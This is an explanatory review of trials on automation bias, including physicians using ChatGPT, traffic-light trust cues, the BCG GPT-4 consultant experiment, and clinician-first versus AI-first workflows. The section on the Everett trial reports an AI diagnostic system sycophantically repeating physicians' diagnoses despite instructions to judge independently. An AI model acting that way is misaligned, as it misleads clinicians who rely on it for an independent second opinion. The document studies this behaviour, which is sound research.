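epocrates, a medical reference service, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that also supports Zwaan and colleagues' second point. Working with AI improved results when people were better than the model, and made them worse when the model was better. The first Lahore trial shows why the standard of comparison matters here, since its physicians did much better with ChatGPT than without it but worse than ChatGPT alone. epocrates also reports that reluctance to follow algorithms is strongest among highly expert decision-makers. A course for senior doctors with a very accurate AI may therefore need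 to spend as much time on accepting right advice as on catching errors.

To decide what to do with a particular patient, a physician needs to know how well an AI performs on similar patients, not just its overall accuracy. In the first trial, ChatGPT outscored the physicians on average but did worse than they did in almost a third of cases.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested on-screen cues about how far to trust an AI's recommendations. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw two cues.

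According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the physicians read prepared text and could not question the chatbot, because the researchers wanted to remove differences in prompting skill. The course's training in prompting was therefore of no use in the test. The registration also required only ten hours of training, so some participants may have had less than the 20 hours given in the earlier trials.

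When physicians in the second group opened a recommendation, they first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below this was the recommendation, with a numerical rating and a coloured light. Three LLMs from different companies produced the rating: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which had also written the recommendations. Each model produced a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

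Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets was 85%. Confidence ratings of 90%, 75% and 60% would average 75% and turn the light red, while ratings of 95%, 90% and 88% would average 91% and turn it orange. A slightly lower confidence rating from just one model would be enough to prevent a green light. Green lights also came with a standard safety warning.

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

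Physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. There is some reason to credit the light, because it changes from case to case and can therefore help physicians tell which advice to doubt. ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so in signal detection terms it can only move the threshold at which they accept advice. This difference may also explain why the cues helped when the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight experiment did not, since that word appeared with every directive, right or wrong.

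The light probably worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. People had inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use it would be checking its own mistakes, and it might rate them as highly as its correct answers. The researchers averaged the ratings of three models because any one of them may be badly calibrated, but averaging offers little protection against an error that all three share. A wrong recommendation with a high rating could then mislead physicians more than one with no rating.

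Other additions to the screen have done less well. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They assessed patients with respiratory failure from vignettes with X-rays, using an AI's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of them also received an explanation of the AI's decision. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians given advice from a deliberately biased AI were accurate in 61.7% of cases without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

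Clinicians who are given an explanation still have to judge for themselves whether the AI's reasoning is sound. The traffic light gives them an assessment that comes partly from other models. This is closer to a second opinion, which was one of the measures that helped in the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

### Training compared with cues on the screen

| Trial | What all the physicians had | What differed between groups | What the comparison measures |
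|---|---|---|---|
| Access to ChatGPT, 2024–25 | AI training | ChatGPT or no LLM | The benefit of ChatGPT to trained physicians |
| Planted errors, 2025 | AI training and optional advice | Errors in three of six recommendations, or none | The harm of wrong advice to trained physicians |
| Traffic light, 2026 | AI training and optional advice with three errors | Accuracy figure and traffic light, or neither | The benefit of cues to trained physicians |

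The trials show that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but because every participant had taken a course, they don't show whether the training made physicians more or less vulnerable. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points to the planted errors instead of 14, which would mean the course helped. They might also have lost only five, if the course made physicians more confident in handling the tool and therefore more willing to trust it.

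For the same reason, the traffic-light trial shows only that cues improved the scores of physicians who had already been trained, not that cues work better than training. Its 7.6-point gain is also not evidence that cues recover about half of the 14.0-point loss. The physicians in the 2026 trial used a newer model, and none of them had clean advice throughout, so there is no baseline score against which to measure recovery.

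Hospitals have practical reasons to want both training and cues. A cue appears at the moment of decision in every case, so physicians don't have to remember a lecture. But it works only in software that includes it, and someone must update the accuracy figure whenever the model changes. A physician who consults an ordinary chatbot on a phone has only training to rely on. Even with cues, physicians need some training to know that a diagnosis marked with an orange light can be wrong.

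Research on medical students suggests that training would have to improve people's ability to tell whether AI has made their answers better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, first without a chatbot and then with one. Accuracy rose overall, mostly among students who had done badly at first. With the chatbot, 65 students improved and 26 got worse, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. All the students had heard the lecture, so it is impossible to tell whether it helped.

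No published trial appears to have compared trained and untrained professionals on planted errors. The Berlin and NASA experiments compared different kinds of preparation, but the comparisons that isolated the effect of preparation used students. A hospital that cannot train all its doctors at once could run such a trial by drawing lots to decide who takes the course first, then testing everyone on the same cases before the rest begin. The trial would need to report scores for right and wrong advice separately. The Lahore researchers planned for 25 physicians in each group to detect an eight-point difference in overall scores. Separate scores would require more physicians or more cases, but a large teaching hospital probably has enough physicians on its staff.

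## Management consultants taught how to prompt an AI

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, came close to the trial that medicine lacks. In 2023, researchers randomly assigned some of the firm's consultants to receive a short training in using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and others to receive GPT-4 with no training. Both groups then used GPT-4 on a business case that it was likely to get wrong. The researchers did not need to plant errors because GPT-4 made real ones. The trained consultants did worse than the untrained ones, but the difference may be due to chance.

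### A case chosen to mislead

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report results for 758 consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The frontier is the limit of what AI can do. They call it jagged because AI may do well at one task and badly at another that looks just as hard. BCG's own account of the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* by Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023), explains that the participants were junior staff who had volunteered. Their part in the experiment counted towards their annual bonuses, which gave them a reason to try hard.

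About half of the consultants (385) developed an idea for a new shoe and wrote the marketing for it, tasks GPT-4 was good at. The other 373 advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional company with three brands, on which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They had an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words, using a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders.

The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand. GPT-4 was likely to miss this when given the instructions, the data and the interviews. Consultants could find the right answer through their own analysis or by pushing GPT-4 to work through the problem. The researchers needed several attempts to design such a case because, even in 2023, they struggled to find realistic work at which good consultants would reliably outperform the model.

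Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which measured each person's skill. One group then did the main task without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 after an overview of how to use it.

### How large the difference was

Of the consultants without AI, 84% chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. Both groups that used GPT-4 did worse than the group without it by more than chance would plausibly produce, so the harm from GPT-4 itself is well established.

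The difference between the two GPT-4 groups is less certain. The group given the overview did about 10.6 percentage points worse, with a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the overview had made no difference) of 0.082. Adjusting for the consultants' skill and background raised the p-value slightly, to between 0.088 and 0.095. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the difference significant at the 10% threshold, which is looser than the usual 5%. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the overview's effect that runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about 23.

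If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 124 people, and the gap is about 13 consultants. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual significance threshold. All the consultants worked on the same case, so the result might differ with another one. Candelon and colleagues write that the trained group did "considerably worse on average", which is true of the averages but leaves out the uncertainty. The result suggests that the overview did not protect the consultants and may have harmed them.

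| | No AI | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 and overview | p-value, overview against GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84% | 70% | 60% | 0.082 |
| Average time on the case | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes | 0.022 |
| Quality of the Kleding memo, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 0.098 |
| Quality of the shoe proposals, out of 10 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 0.029 |

There is stronger evidence that the overview made people faster. Consultants who received the overview spent almost five minutes less on the case than those with GPT-4 alone, and the gap was larger after adjusting for how quickly each person had worked on the earlier task. This could be because they checked less, but better prompts may also have given them usable text sooner.

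GPT-4 improved the memos even when the recommendation was wrong. Graders scored the memos' quality separately from whether they named the right brand. Among the 105 consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.5 points higher than those without it, although the estimate is imprecise with so few people. A manager who judged the memos by how well they read would have had little warning of the mistake, and might have preferred a wrong memo written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it.

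### Where copying paid off

On the shoe task, consultants given the overview scored slightly higher than those with GPT-4 alone and copied more of its text. To measure copying, the researchers counted the fewest character changes needed to turn GPT-4's closest response into the consultant's answer, divided that by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from one. A score of one means a word-for-word copy. The most common average score was about 0.87, which corresponds to changing a few words.

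Consultants who changed GPT-4's draft less tended to produce better shoe proposals. Candelon and colleagues report that each 10% departure from the draft was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. This is a correlation, and the consultants who edited most may have started with worse drafts. But it suggests that many of them were making good text worse, which is a form of under-reliance.

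The overview may therefore have made consultants follow GPT-4 more on both tasks, which helped on the task the model did well and hurt on the one it did badly. In signal detection terms, their threshold for accepting its answers would have fallen, but their ability to tell good answers from bad would not have changed. The experiment can't confirm this, because different people did the two tasks and the published analysis of copying covers only the shoe task.

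It also matters how often a firm's work resembles the Kleding case. Suppose GPT-4 were right in nine cases out of ten, and the overview really did lower performance by 10.6 points in the tenth. An improvement of 1.2 points in each of the other nine would make up for it. The researchers did not include a business case that GPT-4 got right, so nobody knows whether the overview would help that much. A firm might still decide against the overview if the tenth case is the one on which a client spends the most money.

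### A warning that did not help

According to Candelon and colleagues, the training taught consultants how to use GPT-4 and taught some of them when to doubt it. The overview took about 30 minutes. Consultants heard about good practice in using GPT-4, saw an example, and then tried it on the task they had just completed without AI. Those assigned to the Kleding case also heard about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems. The trainers showed them an example of the model failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such work.

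These consultants had a specific warning about the kind of task they were about to do, but 40% of them still got it wrong, compared with 16% of consultants working without AI. A warning alone had not prepared the Berlin students either.

Explaining automation bias worked better in Skitka's study, perhaps because her students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge. A consultant who knows that GPT-4 may be wrong still doesn't know where to look for a mistake. To check its choice of brand, the consultant has to read the interviews and redo the spreadsheet analysis, which is most of the work GPT-4 was supposed to save.

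The practice part of the overview could have made up for this, but its description mentions no feedback on whether GPT-4's answers were right. Without feedback, a consultant could finish the exercise impressed by a fluent but wrong answer. A trainer could instead use the same half hour to have people solve a case with the model, show them the correct answer and ask them to find the sentence in the interviews that the model had overlooked. The BCG experiment did not test this approach.

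### Confidence and persuasion

Candelon and colleagues suspect that training made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. They add that their result does not mean all training is ineffective.

Research on confidence supports part of this idea. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a team-building retreat for colleagues. In the first of two studies, 200 people could ask for advice from an AI. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received it. ChatGPT had written the advice beforehand, and the researchers had removed one important step from it. Participants in the first study rated their confidence from one to seven before and after each plan. They also read a notice that AI systems can make mistakes and that users should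 consider checking important information.

Receiving the advice increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Those who chose to use it wrote more detailed plans but did not check the text thoroughly and missed important information. They had some reason to look for gaps, since the most complete plans could win a $10 bonus.

Participants in the first study could not write their own prompts, so their greater confidence can't have come from feeling that they were good at prompting. Seeing the advice seems to have been enough to make them more confident. Overconfidence of this kind could plausibly explain why consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it. It is a weaker explanation of why the overview might have made things worse still, because both GPT-4 groups saw plenty of the model's output, and the overview would have to have raised confidence further. The researchers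 could have checked for this by asking the consultants, before they submitted the memo, how sure they were of the brand they had chosen.

Persuasive writing, like an explanation, may not show how a model reached its answer. Many participants told Candelon and colleagues informally that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing, although the model had produced those reasons after making its recommendation. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". Both remarks could describe anyone who used GPT-4, with or without the training. Better prompts may have produced more convincing memos, and the trained group's memos did score higher, but that difference is as uncertain as the one in correct answers.

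Another possible explanation is that people may think their employer wants them to use a tool if it spends half an hour showing them how, just before a task that counts towards their bonus. A short caution would do little to change that impression. A future experiment could test this by giving one group training of the same length devoted entirely to checking the tool's output.

### Skill, and ways of dividing the work

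Candelon and colleagues report that among consultants who had done best on the earlier task without AI, GPT-4 raised performance on the shoe task by 17% but lowered it on the Kleding case by 17%. A firm therefore could not protect itself from such losses just by limiting the model to its strongest juniors.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also studied how 244 consultants worked with GPT-4 on the case, and described two approaches. Those they called centaurs divided the work between themselves and the model. One, for example, analysed the data and chose a brand alone, then gave GPT-4 the facts and had it draft the memo. Those they called cyborgs worked with the model throughout, asking it to explain its logic, pointing out contradictions and telling it to reconsider.

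The centaur in that example had chosen a brand before asking GPT-4 for help, and so had little exposure to its wrong recommendation. A course could teach consultants to decide first in business cases, then use the model to write. The cyborgs' habit of questioning the model could also work, but only if the consultant notices a contradiction. The researchers had not yet measured whether either approach led to more correct answers, so neither is a proven training method.

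### Better calibration in a military academy

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for people with a much longer professional education. It compared people at the United States Military Academy, which educates future army officers, with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The researchers conclude that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the risk of this bias.

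The comparison is weaker evidence for training than the BCG experiment, although its result is more encouraging. An academy selects its students, so their better calibration might come from their courses or from the kind of person who applies and gets in. The paper also points out that an army may use a flawed system because senior leaders decided to adopt it, in which case training the operator would not address the cause.

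### When an AI gives less advice

Employers can also try to change how people rely on AI by changing the system. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested an AI that sometimes declined to advise people on personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on every decision. It told the others that it would advise selectively, then withheld advice on a random selection of decisions. Its advice was always sound, and participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

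People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance were more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was selective about giving it. Their acceptance still declined over the course of the decisions, but more slowly. The researchers attribute this to people having to make the effort of weighing the AI's view against their own less often. People less confident in their knowledge tended to accept the selective AI's advice less. Since the advice was good, this would mean more under-reliance in the group that probably needed help most.

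Consultants have reason to think well of their own judgement, so consultancies might gain from such a system. But the experiment measured how people saw themselves, not their professional expertise. The AI also never gave bad advice, so the experiment's main result is little help in predicting whether people would catch an error like the one in the Kleding case.

### What better models change

The BCG experiment used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, and its percentages apply to that model. Language models are now far more capable, and a current one might well notice what the interviews revealed about Kleding's brands. The experiment is still useful evidence of what professionals do with a convincing wrong answer, but it can't be used to estimate how often they will encounter one.

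The content of the warning is also dated. In 2023, trainers had good reason to caution consultants against relying on GPT-4 to solve business problems. The same caution today could lead people to reject sound analysis, which does more harm as the model improves. Candelon and colleagues urged leaders to keep revisiting their decisions about where to use AI as its abilities grow. Courses need to be reviewed as regularly, because an example of a model failing at reasoning may be out of date by the next release.

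Trainers will also find it harder to produce good practice cases as models improve. The BCG researchers had to search for a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. A firm could run its current model on past projects whose outcomes it knows, keep the ones the model gets wrong, and mix them with a larger number that it gets right. Consultants would then practise on the model's real errors, and the firm could see whether they had learned to find those errors or had only become more reluctant to agree with the model.

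## Clinicians who judge before or after the AI

Some of the BCG consultants chose a brand themselves before asking GPT-4 for help, but the researchers did not measure whether this protected them. Physicians can also make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or they can read the AI's diagnosis first and consider the patient with it in mind. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians.

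### Two workflows

The researchers built their system by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions rather than retraining it. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. Their answers followed the same format as in Lahore, from three possible diagnoses to the next steps. Goh and colleagues had used the same vignettes and questions in their earlier trial, where access to an LLM made no measurable difference.

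The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the vignette into the system, read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. The other 43 answered first, using only conventional resources. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and had to decide whether to revise their answers.

The system also summarized agreements and disagreements in a table of the candidate diagnoses. The table showed whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, and included a short critique of each. The clinician-first group saw the summary straight after the AI's analysis, while the AI-first group could choose to open it. Physicians in both groups could then question the system before submitting their answers.

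A physician using an ordinary chatbot has to find the disagreements alone and may skim the AI's list for matching diagnoses. A row marked as coming only from the AI is harder to overlook. However, the system left out the summary in 10% of the clinician-first cases.

Participants received a short demonstration and a reminder that the AI could be wrong, but no course. The trial therefore tested a procedure that a course could teach. Physicians who had practised the procedure might do better or worse.

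### Scores with and without the AI

| Who answered | Average score | Gain over physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (95% CI 4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% | 9.9 points (95% CI 4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | 12 points, from the averages |

The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the clinician-first group's average score before consulting the system, so the 6.8-point gain includes whatever the physicians would have gained just by looking at the case again. They might also have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise, although their average was close to the 74% median of physicians in Goh's trial who worked without AI and had no second attempt.

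The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the clinician-first group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which determine a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons in a study the researchers call exploratory, so the scores give only weak evidence for putting the AI first and none for putting the clinician first.

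In the clinician-first group, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Fourteen of the 43 physicians asked the system no questions after pasting in their answers, but all 14 still changed something. Nearly all participants in both groups agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

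The AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so the averages mostly reflect how well physicians used good advice. They don't show which order better protects patients when the advice is bad. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in the advice, as in Lahore, and compare the two orders on those cases separately.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over Goh's result to their customised system. This is plausible, but no group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot, and the participants in the two trials differed. In Goh's trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in Everett's. A year of everyday practice with chatbots might account for some of the improvement.

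### An AI that repeats the clinician's answer

The clinician-first workflow was meant to produce two independent opinions. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering anything the physician had written, although it received both at once. The researcher who ran the sessions saw signs in the transcripts that this had not worked, so the team examined 58 cases, half from each group.

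When the AI had seen the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases (14 of 29). Lists that the AI produced from the vignette alone contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same patient in only 3% of cases (1 of 29). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The effect looks large, but its size is uncertain because the sample came from just two vignettes and the researchers looked for the effect after seeing hints of it.

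Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Everett and colleagues note that other researchers have linked it to a training method that rewards the answers people prefer. Sycophancy makes the AI's agreement less informative in a joint decision. A physician who lists a wrong diagnosis may see it repeated in the AI's list and take this as confirmation. The AI may also be less likely to suggest a diagnosis the physician missed, and finding missed diagnoses is the main reason to ask for a second opinion.

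Telling the model to ignore the physician's answers was not enough. Withholding them would be more reliable. The physician would write them down elsewhere, give the model only the facts of the case, and compare the two lists afterwards. Software could also withhold the physician's answers until the model has given its own.

The wording of a question can also reveal what the doctor thinks. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) describes a patient on a ventilator in a Boston hospital who tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia. The physician, Raja-Elie Abdulnour, remembered that the patient had also tested positive months earlier, and suspected that the new result was left over from the old infection. He consulted OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, and it agreed that the result could be a false positive. If he had mentioned his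 suspicion in the question, its agreement would have been weak evidence. But he also read the references it gave before telling his team not to switch to a narrower antibiotic. Later testing supported the decision.

### Steps for handling a disagreement

Clinicians also need to know what to do when the AI's answer differs from theirs. Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, argues that medical teachers respond to such conflicts inconsistently or not at all. She proposes that they bring the conflict into the open, explore the reasons for it, evaluate both views and then decide, with responsibility remaining with the clinician. Nobody has yet tested her framework. Combined with the clinician-first workflow and a rule for involving someone else, it suggests five steps that a course could teach:

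1. Write down a judgement before seeing the AI's, with a note of how certain it is and what would change it.
2. Get the AI's judgement from the facts of the case alone.
3. State in one sentence where the two judgements differ.
4. Look for evidence that would come out differently depending on which judgement is right.
5. If the evidence does not settle the matter in the time available, call a third person, following a rule agreed in advance.

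The first step prevents people from persuading themselves that they had agreed with the AI all along. The third step matters because a disagreement about a diagnosis may be about something narrower, such as whether a test result is reliable. The third step also makes it harder for physicians to overrule the AI casually, since a physician who can't say what the AI got wrong has little reason to reject its advice.

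A rule for the fifth step should specify which disagreements require a call, whom to call, how soon, and how to keep the patient safe in the meantime. Without a rule, juniors have to decide for themselves whether to disturb a senior, and many hesitate. The third person should hear the findings before either opinion, because otherwise they may anchor on one as easily as the first physician did. A second person is not automatically a safeguard, since Skitka's co-pilots did not reduce errors.

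The procedure begins only when the clinician and the AI disagree, so it does not catch a mistake that both make.

### A patient with chest pain

One of Heslin's hypothetical cases shows how the steps could work. A 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain. A medical student finds that the pain is sharp, changes with her position and returns when the student presses on her chest. Her electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is normal, and she has no worrying risk factors.

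The student writes that the pain probably comes from the chest wall and that the woman can go home with a cardiology appointment. The student adds that a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, would change this view. The student opens the hospital's AI tool only after writing this down. The tool, which has already used her record, rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admitting her for repeated troponin tests.

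The student's assessment and the tool's differ on whether the woman's risk is low enough for her to leave before the blood tests. Neither is meant to establish whether she has a heart problem. Heslin suggests asking which information the algorithm uses and what it might have missed. Here, the tool processed the complaint "chest pain" but may not have taken account of what the student found by pressing on her chest.

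If so, the student can explain the disagreement but doesn't yet have a reason to send the patient home, because someone with a tender chest wall can also have a heart problem. A troponin test would help to decide. The AI has recommended one, and the student had already said that the result could change their mind. The student can therefore accept the test and still doubt that the patient needs admission.

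Suppose the department's rule is that when the AI rates a patient at higher risk than the student does, the student must call the supervising physician before the patient goes home. The patient stays under observation until the physician decides. The student presents the examination and test results first, then the two assessments. For the last stage, Heslin asks how to document the decision, how to explain it to the patient, and what follow-up the remaining uncertainty requires.

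Her article leaves the outcome open, so an instructor who wants to give feedback would have to supply one. Writing two versions would be sensible, one in which the troponin rises and one in which it stays normal. Students who saw only the first would learn to defer to the tool, and those who saw only the second would learn to dismiss it.

### When combining helps

Whether a joint decision counts as an improvement depends on what it is compared with. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but did not do better than the better of the two alone (synergy). This is the meta-analysis that epocrates cited, in which adding people to a model that outperformed them made results worse.

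Its literature search ended too early to include much work on generative AI, but newer evidence shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update, pooled 1,955 comparisons of human-AI combinations with people working alone. The combinations did better by 0.53 standard deviations (95% CI 0.45 to 0.61), compared with 0.64 in the earlier analysis. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone. In those, the combinations did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% CI 0.18 to 0.52), compared with 0.23 in the earlier analysis.

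*AutoAnalysis* found that over 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so these averages are of little use for predicting how a particular tool will perform in a particular clinic. The second comparison is also demanding, because researchers compare the combination with the better performer after they know which one that is, whereas a hospital often has to choose without knowing.

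The pattern in medicine is similar. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams of clinicians and AI rarely got the full benefit of combining their strengths. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and describe the results as mixed.

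Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians gained more when they considered the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they considered them one after the other. Like the Everett trial, this counts against the first of the five steps. It is probably because people follow the AI more when they see its answer early, which improves their accuracy if the AI is usually right. Suppose that showing the AI's answer first makes physicians follow an extra 5% of its right advice and an extra 15% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy would rise by three percentage points if the AI were right in 90% of cases, but fall by three if it were right in 60%.

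So a course should not promise that deciding first will make decisions more accurate. The better reasons for deciding first are that it keeps clinicians in practice and leaves a record of what they would have done unaided. It is also the more cautious choice when a tool's accuracy on local patients is still unknown.

How certain the clinician and the AI are may matter more than which of them judges first. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one standard measure, the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did no better on average with the AI's help, because they gave its output too little weight. Combining their judgement with the AI's worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice from the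 AI did harm. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure.

This arrangement would work only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. It would also remove the human check from cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

### Whether a human check makes decisions worse

Some physicians and investors argue that removing this check would often be an improvement. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to lower its accuracy. They predict that AI could be ready to do some, and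 perhaps many, clinical tasks autonomously by 2030.

A person who checks an AI's answers improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a physician mistakenly rejects 5% of its right answers, the physician introduces 4.5 errors and must correct nearly half of the AI's ten errors to break even. If the AI is right in 98 cases, the same physician introduces 4.9 errors and would not break even even after correcting both of the AI's errors. Zwaan and colleagues' point that the right response depends on how good the AI is therefore applies to the human check as well as to the training.

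Emanuel and his co-authors rely partly on the 2024 meta-analysis and Liu's review, which do point in this direction. Some of their other evidence is less convincing. In one comparison, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay also cites chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. But a medical AI may depend on someone to examine the patient, whereas a chess program is given the full position.

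The same problem affects the Everett trial, where the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. The vignettes already contained the history, examination and test results, so the trial did not measure the work of gathering this information. According to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), a review of more than 500 medical AI studies found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that physicians still match or outperform AI on some problems, including cases with unusual features. Two of the co-authors, Neal and Vinod Khosla, have business interests in medical AI, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely but does not refute their argument.

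The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support physicians and not replace them. That position can rest on accountability as well as accuracy, but it does not resolve the problem that clinicians who overrule a very accurate AI can add more errors than they correct. A hospital that wants to keep clinician review while limiting these errors could allow clinicians to overrule such an AI only when they have a specific reason, such as a finding the AI did not have. It could then track how often these overrides are right. If they usually make things worse, even with training, the case for letting the AI decide that kind of question becomes strong.

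### What independent judgement requires

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer is useful only if the clinician can make a sound judgement without it. Clinicians traditionally learned this skill by doing the work themselves, and AI might help them learn it or take away the practice they need.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Tutor?*, separated these possibilities in a field experiment with 336 second-year medical students at West China Hospital. All the students heard a one-hour lecture on diagnosing lung disease, then watched a 25-minute recorded workshop in which the same expert discussed real patients. In the version shown to half of the students, an AI had outlined suspicious nodules on the scans and estimated the probability of cancer, and the expert explained these annotations. In the final test, the students judged whether the nodules on 30 scans were cancerous,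 and half of each group had the AI's help.

The main measure was a score that added the student's confidence, on a scale from one to ten, for each right answer and subtracted it for each wrong one. Having the AI during the test raised the score by about 60 points among students with ordinary training. Having it only during training raised the score by about 22 points. Students who had the AI during both training and the test did best.

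However, students who trained on AI-annotated scans and then took the test without AI missed more cancers than students with ordinary training, although they raised fewer false alarms. Students who had the AI only during the test also missed more cancers. Only students who had it in both training and the test found more cancers while keeping down the share of their positive diagnoses that were false alarms.

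He and colleagues also counted how often students followed right and wrong advice. Their figures imply that the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, so we can estimate what the students' checks achieved.

| | AI in the test only | AI in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| AI errors caught per 100 scans | 11 | 11 |
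| Right answers spoiled per 100 scans | 19 | 13 |
| Correct diagnoses per 100 scans | 75 | 81 |

The training made students follow more of the right advice without making them follow noticeably more of the wrong advice. Their ability to tell the two apart (discrimination, in signal detection terms) rose from about 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations. Neither the warnings in Berlin nor the overview at BCG appears to have produced such an improvement. The students may have learned how the AI evaluates scans, as the researchers believe, or they may just have become better at reading scans themselves.

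Still, both groups would have done better by copying the AI, which was right on about 83 of 100 scans. Emanuel's argument holds for these students, though the training reduced the number of correct diagnoses they lost by checking the AI from about eight to two. They were beginners with less than two hours of instruction, and they were tested right after the training. Experienced radiologists might catch more of the AI's errors, and the students might have lost their advantage within a month.

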